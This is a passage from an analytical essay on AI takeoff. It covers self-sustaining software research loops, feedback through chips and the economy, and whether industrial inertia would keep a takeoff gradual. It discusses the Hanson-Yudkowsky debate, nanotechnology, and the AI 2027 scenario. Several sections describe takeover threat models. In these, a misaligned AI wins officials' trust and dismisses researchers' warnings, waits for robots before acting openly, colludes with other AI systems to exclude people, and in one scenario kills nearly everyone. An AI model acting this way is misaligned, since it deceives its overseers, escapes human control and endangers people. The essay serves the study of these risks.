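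Weak links could explain part of the difference. If people still have to do 74% of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited AI labour on the other 26% raises research output to at most 1.8 times its original level, even if everyone it replaces moves to the remaining tasks. Timing probably matters too, because a model released in early September had finished most of its training before August, so Claude's recent work may show up only in later models.

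Anthropic researchers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more research progress. The quality of research decisions may be a more informative measure. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

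Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to test whether the software loop can already sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the first quantity at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and put the last quantity at about 6.5. The middle quantity therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

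Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. Based on METR's survey figures, the gain per point would be only 2 to 4%. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold total gain over those 16 points.

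Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but they think it is getting stronger. An average over 16 points could easily obscure that strengthening. If productivity doubled over the last five points, from two to four times its original level, each point added 15%, which is about the threshold. Productivity at individual tasks also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research needs computing as well as labour.

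### Loops that run through the economy

Even if the software loop is too weak by itself, AI progress could accelerate with the help of money and chips. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and more chips make AI better. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek developed a general theory of such combinations in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues use their result to derive a simpler condition for AI, which is roughly

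strength of the software loop + strength of the loops through chips and data > 1

Without other feedback loops, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade. If the loops through chips and data added 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would eventually accelerate.

These additional economic loops expose the capabilities takeoff to physical delays. A company that earns more from a better model still has to wait for data centres, power and chips before it can train a larger one. The condition for acceleration determines whether progress accelerates, but not how soon. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

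So far, investors have paid for chips long before AI has had much effect on the economy. But if capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in about five years. AI would have to raise output substantially before then, or the growth in computing would slow. Local opposition is already an obstacle in some places. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

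How much a slow economy would slow AI therefore depends heavily on the strength of the software loop. If r is well above 1 with chips held fixed, the chips companies already own could be enough for a rapid capabilities takeoff. If r is somewhat below 1, AI can keep improving quickly only while the supply of computing grows, so delays to turbines or chip plants would also delay AI.

### Fields that need feedback from real use

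AI might also depend on the economy because its developers, like the firms in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, may learn mainly from its use. If they have to see where one model fails at real work before they can build a better one, slow adoption would hold back AI's abilities too. How far this is true seems to vary greatly between fields.

A slow economy would hold back AI least in coding and mathematics. A computer can run a program against a set of tests in minutes, and proof-checking software can verify a formal proof. A laboratory can therefore give a model millions of problems, check the answers automatically and train it on the results, without any customers. Ord notes that much of the recent progress in AI has come from this kind of training. Customers still find faults that tests miss, so a slow economy could hold back progress in these fields a little.

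Medical treatments have to be tested on patients to find out whether they work. Even Moderna's largest Covid vaccine trial took 18 weeks, so fewer than three such trials would fit into a year if each depended on the results of the last. A laboratory could run thousands of rounds of automatic tests in the same year. Hospitals that were slow to adopt AI would also provide fewer records of its errors.

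Manufacturing is probably somewhere in between. Engineers can test a factory layout in a simulation, but the simulation is only as accurate as the measurements it is built on. An AI that had never seen a chip plant in operation would have had to learn many of the same things TSMC's engineers learned while getting the Kumamoto plant to work.

In AI research, AI can quickly test whether a change makes a model cheaper to run, but finding out whether a new design works at the largest scale may take months and many chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress could accelerate in a narrow set of abilities, such as coding, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient, before it accelerates in the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. By Davidson's measure, which counts all cognitive tasks, such a capabilities takeoff would start fast, then stall partway.

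Progress in the narrow abilities might also help with the others, because AI researchers might find algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. A junior doctor learns from thousands of patients rather than millions, and an AI that could do the same would need only a few hospitals to adopt it before it became useful to the rest. But Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most progress in algorithms has come from better data. If so, a shortage of data from hospitals and factories would be a serious obstacle.

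## Would inertia in production keep an AI takeoff gradual?

Slow change in factories, firms and laws would seem to give people warning of an AI takeoff and years to respond. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the reasoning. On this view, a shortage of computing power and other limits slow AI progress, while construction times and regulation slow its effect on the economy. AI therefore improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including some chip factories, and uses the extra chips to improve a little more, in a process that takes decades.

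This conclusion depends on both kinds of limit. If the software feedback loop is strong, AI could far surpass people while the economy still looks much as it does today. Slow production would then constrain AI only to the extent that AI relied on the economy to get things done.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed about this since at least 1999. Hanson expects growth to come from many producers who depend on one another, while Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable system could build its own technology with little outside help.

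Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argued that people who expect dramatic change tend to imagine too much self-sufficiency. Most companies use parts from distant factories, which in turn buy materials from elsewhere. This is worth the shipping because specialists who work near one another improve their products much faster. In the past, regions cut off from others grew more slowly. Hanson wrote that for a small group to outgrow everyone else, it would need a field in which progress depended only on its own advances and those advances were enough to overpower the world, and he knew of no such technology.

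*Economics Of The Singularity*, a later article by Hanson in IEEE Spectrum, adds that most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use a product, not from laboratories. Computers doubled in power for the same price every couple of years, but someone typing letters on one hardly noticed. Hanson expects the world economy to improve most smoothly of all, because it combines so many products and organisations.

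His argument is more about who would grow than how fast. He pointed out that the world economy doubled about every thousand years before the Industrial Revolution and about every 15 years in the twentieth century, and he thought another acceleration was possible. Binder's automated economy doubles about every year, and its industries depend on one another completely. Interdependence makes it less likely that one laboratory will leave everyone else behind, but it doesn't guarantee a gradual impact takeoff.

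In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), part of an online debate with Hanson and others that was later published as a book, Yudkowsky argued that a producer gains more from its discoveries if it makes its own inputs. A software company buys its chips from Intel and its electricity from a utility, so it can't use its discoveries to make either cheaper. A producer that made its own machines, chips and power could apply each discovery to all of them, and the better machines would help it make more discoveries.

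He also expected such producers to make rivalries less stable. Today, a laboratory that finds a way to make batteries 50% better still needs someone to build a factory, and often that never happens. If factories could rebuild themselves in minutes, the same discovery might change the balance between two armies that day.

Yudkowsky conceded that self-sufficiency comes by degrees. Machines might make 25%, 90% or 99% of their own parts, so countries in a race would probably reach each stage at about the same time. Design and debugging would also remain hard after manufacturing became easy, so he was willing to believe that nobody would gain a sudden advantage from new manufacturing technology alone. He was more worried about AI, which could do the designing as well.

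A producer that depends on outside suppliers can still grow a great deal before that dependence stops it. Suppose a group of robot factories makes everything except its chips, and at first uses a thousandth of the world's chip supply. If the group doubles every year and chip output stays the same, it will need all the world's chips after ten years, when it will be about a thousand times its original size. Chip makers could choose to stop it much sooner.

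Trade among AI systems might not protect people either. In the discussion below his essay, Yudkowsky suggested that several systems could share improvements of no use to human brains, and then agree on a future that left people out.

### Machinery that copies itself

Molecular manufacturing, the last stage of Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion, would be the most extreme way around industrial delay. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build things by placing molecules one at a time. They could copy themselves and make solar cells to power the copies, so they would hardly need mines, toolmakers or power stations. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist, quotes Yudkowsky's strongest version of the idea, in which microscopic machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, and then kill people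 everywhere at once.

If such machines worked, their initial number would hardly matter, because one gram of them, doubling every day, would become a million tonnes in 40 days.

The physicist's essay describes an attempt at the first step. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a project that hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, and they wanted to use a fine tip to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Because a tip can't grip and release an atom, it has to bond to the atom, press it onto the surface until the two bond, and then pull away without taking the atom with it. In early simulations, one design failed at this four times out of five and another failed every time. Neighbouring tips could also stick together. In a later simulation the better design always worked, but the physicist doubts that result.

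The only experimenters to join the project were Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham. They spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. They then switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, which was an achievement but not a step towards a factory. Moriarty told the physicist in 2023 that nobody had yet used such tips to build even a simple three-dimensional structure. The physicist guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they are possible at all.

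Errors would be another problem. Suppose a machine consists of *n* atoms, and each has a chance *p* of ending up in the wrong place. The chance that the whole machine is perfect is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

At one error per million placements, 37% of machines with a million atoms would be perfect. Machines with a billion atoms, still smaller than a bacterium, would each have about a thousand errors. Unless the machines could tolerate or repair faults, copies of copies would get steadily worse. Yudkowsky himself criticised Drexler for assuming that a broken part always fails immediately, visibly and without side effects. Szabo points out in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that a bacterium needs thousands of different chemical reactions to turn food into another bacterium, and still depends heavily on its surroundings.

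Hanson objected on economic grounds that precise control of atoms would directly cheapen only the physical capital used in manufacturing. When he wrote, that capital accounted for about 5% of US output, and manufacturing as a whole for about 15%. A machine that replaced the rest of manufacturing would also have to handle quality control, waste and its own mistakes, which would take far better AI than existed at the time. The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky's scenario, which begins with far better AI.

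Kokotajlo made a similar point in reply to the physicist's essay. He thought that slow progress by a few human researchers was weak evidence of what a million superintelligent AI systems could do in a few years. His "wild guess" was a 50% chance of some kind of powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance of one made of diamond-like material. The physicist answered that laboratory staff work at human speed and that building an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years, though Kokotajlo thought it might take less than a year.

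Neither of them had much evidence for these numbers. The failed experiments are a good reason to doubt any plan that needs diamond, but a weaker reason to doubt plans that use other materials, since living cells already copy themselves. A large country with its own mines, steelworks, chip plants and robots could also become self-sufficient without nanotechnology, using familiar machinery, although it would have to build much of that machinery first. Yudkowsky once expected something closer to this. In a mailing-list reply to Hanson, *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wrote that a sudden takeover would probably need a large country, or at least a small one or a major corporation, unless AI could already do much of the design work.

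### Losing control before output rises

Kokotajlo also objects that, even if AI needs ordinary factories, world output is a poor measure of an AI takeoff, because what matters most is when people lose the ability to prevent a disaster. He calls this the point of no return. It could be undramatic, such as when a company comes to rely so heavily on a misaligned system that nobody will ever switch it off.

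Better AI could cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but the two may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than people in many jobs. Firms also have to design new products, build factories and win customers from established competitors. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive for most of this work, but could be well worth the money as an adviser to a political party. It might not need to overpower anyone. If only a few researchers suspected that it was misaligned, it would just have to convince the authorities that those researchers were worrying too much.

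Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output only began to grow very fast around 1850. The example is less clear for the leading countries. Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, almost three times as fast as in the previous five centuries, so a careful observer might have noticed a change. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

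He thinks Christiano's test, which counts a takeoff as slow if a four-year doubling of output comes before the first one-year doubling, could mislead people in either direction. If firms take years to adopt AI, everyone might be alarmed by its abilities long before output moved, and growth might then go from 3% a year to 300% with no four-year doubling in between. This takeoff would count as fast despite the ample warning. A takeoff could also count as slow when hardly anyone saw it coming. For example, a government project might suddenly produce an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, and soon lose control of it, while output accelerated gradually because the system was too expensive for most work.

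Kokotajlo would rather ask whether smaller failures came before a catastrophic one, how worried people were, and how many different projects and kinds of AI were near the frontier. These are harder to measure than output, but they matter more to whether people could respond.

His argument shows that people could lose control before growth rises, but he doesn't claim to show that they would. An AI that needed human workers to keep its power stations running would have good reason to wait for robots before acting openly against people. Inertia in production could therefore delay the visible part of a takeover by years. The delay would be of little use if people could no longer take power away from the AI once the takeover became visible.

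### Effects that need little new equipment

Some of AI's most important effects, such as faster research, could come from computers that already exist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) predicts that AI will speed up research most in fields that need few slow or expensive experiments, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. A new algorithm can be in use around the world within days of its discovery.

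Cyber operations also need little construction. An AI that was very good at finding weaknesses in software could help its user steal information or shut down services. Inertia could make the damage worse, because a hospital or an electricity company may need months to test and install a fix, and an attacker could exploit the weakness in the meantime.

An AI could try to persuade people through the phones they already own. It is uncertain how much this would achieve, since people have limited attention and may distrust what a machine tells them. But an AI wouldn't have to persuade most voters if a few hundred senior officials trusted it.

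A reader of *Total Nano Domination* gave an example from the Second World War. By the end of the war Britain had ten Colossus computers, which helped its codebreakers read messages between German commanders. Ten machines made no visible difference to British output, but they gave the Allies valuable information before and after the Normandy landings. The Allies still needed armies to act on that information and win the war. Abilities like codebreaking are probably most dangerous when combined with forces, money or authority that somebody already has.

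### What a two-year lead is worth

Physical production would still matter a great deal in a contest between countries. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before an equal rival becomes four times as large, and it stays four times as large for as long as both keep growing. In general,

ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Output doubles every | Ratio with a six-month lead | Ratio with a two-year lead |
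|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 16 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 4 |
| 14 months | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 26 months | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 23 years, as now | 1.02 | 1.06 |

A two-year lead hardly matters at today's growth rates. It could be decisive in an economy that doubles every year, but growth would start more slowly than that. In one version of Binder's transition model, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. When the leader reached four times today's energy output, a rival on the same path two years behind would have a little over twice today's. The leader would be less than twice as large as the rival, and its advantage would have been even smaller in the first few years.

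The calculation also assumes that the rival does nothing useful while it waits. It could buy machines from the leader or steal designs, and copying software is much easier than copying a steelworks. The rival could also start with more industry. If it had twice as much as the leader, a two-year lead would leave the leader with only twice as much as the rival, instead of four times as much. A frightened rival might also sabotage the leader's factories while it still could.

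In Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the whole world. If a country with a quarter of world output grew while other economies stayed the same size, it would match their combined output after about 1.6 doublings. They also compare having twice a rival's GDP with a 30-year lead in technology, which they think could be enough for military dominance. This comparison seems to overstate the advantage of a larger economy, because doubling output using 2017 methods would provide twice as many of the old weapons, without the improvements that come with 30 years of normal growth. The larger economy could spend more on research, but that would take time, and a rival with nuclear missiles could threaten it in the meantime.

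### Robot factories in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, combines a loss of control with an industrial explosion. In the version where the AI race continues, an American company's misaligned AI becomes a trusted government adviser in late 2027 through useful advice and ordinary lobbying. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control.

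In the scenario, the factories come afterwards, in 2028, when the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and most regulations don't apply. AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month, and they would double in size in about a year even without outside trade. The AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, when people have become an obstacle to further expansion.

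In the scenario, people lose control while output is growing. GDP is already rising quickly in December 2027, mainly because of new software, but most people take the growth as good news. A clearer warning came two months earlier, when someone leaked a memo saying that the previous model might be working against its makers. The company and the government kept using the model because they were afraid of falling behind China.

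A million robots a month is 12 million a year, or about 750 times the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025, though the scenario's robots come in many forms. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible three years after a sudden rise in demand. In *AI 2027*, production reaches a million robots a month less than a year after the zones are created. Denain and Rivière assumed human engineers, but superhuman ones could design robots that needed fewer scarce parts. Somebody would still have to make the machines that cut the gears, though, so the scenario's pace looks too fast by at least a year.

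Its long-run growth rate is easier to defend. *AI 2027* points out that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. That is weak evidence, because the factory buys its steel and most of its parts from suppliers and can't build another factory out of cars. But Binder's calculation includes those suppliers and also gives a doubling time of about a year.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's early predictions and found that progress on the quantities it measured was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

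In the original scenario, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this capabilities takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project also expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which would shift it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates come from stretching the scenario to fit one year of data, and the forecasters' expectations differ from them. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029, with superintelligence about one year later. His colleague Eli Lifland expected fully automated programming in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

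None of the graded predictions was about robots or factories, so the grading provides little evidence about how fast the zones could grow. If the zones still reached a million robots a month one year after superintelligence, that would be in about mid-2031. The extra two and a half years would make that production rate more plausible, since ordinary robot makers and their suppliers would have longer to expand.

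### Warning and time to respond

Inertia would give people the most warning of an industrial explosion. Anyone building millions of robots would first have to order gearboxes, turbines and transformers, and then build mines and power stations that satellites could see. This would take years, giving governments time to tax the new industries, agree on inspections or restrict chip exports, and giving workers some time to find other jobs.

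People couldn't tell from the factories whether the AI running them was safe, though. An aligned AI and a misaligned one waiting for enough robots might build the same power stations and report the same growth. Several prosperous years could even lead people to give a misaligned system more authority, as they do in *AI 2027*.

Inertia would also give little warning of a cyberattack, a breakthrough in AI research or a gradual transfer of decisions to AI. People would have to look for these directly, for example by testing models before release and tracking how much of its research an AI company has handed over to AI. Governments can act on such evidence before economic output changes, as the United States did when it restricted exports of Claude Fable 5. But officials might not respond to a more capable model that a company used only internally, because they might not know about it.

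Governments would also have to respond faster than they usually do. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to technology advancing at its normal speed while people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the US had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Officials would have more time to deal with new factories if construction were slow, but their slow procedures would make it harder to deal with anything AI could do without new factories.
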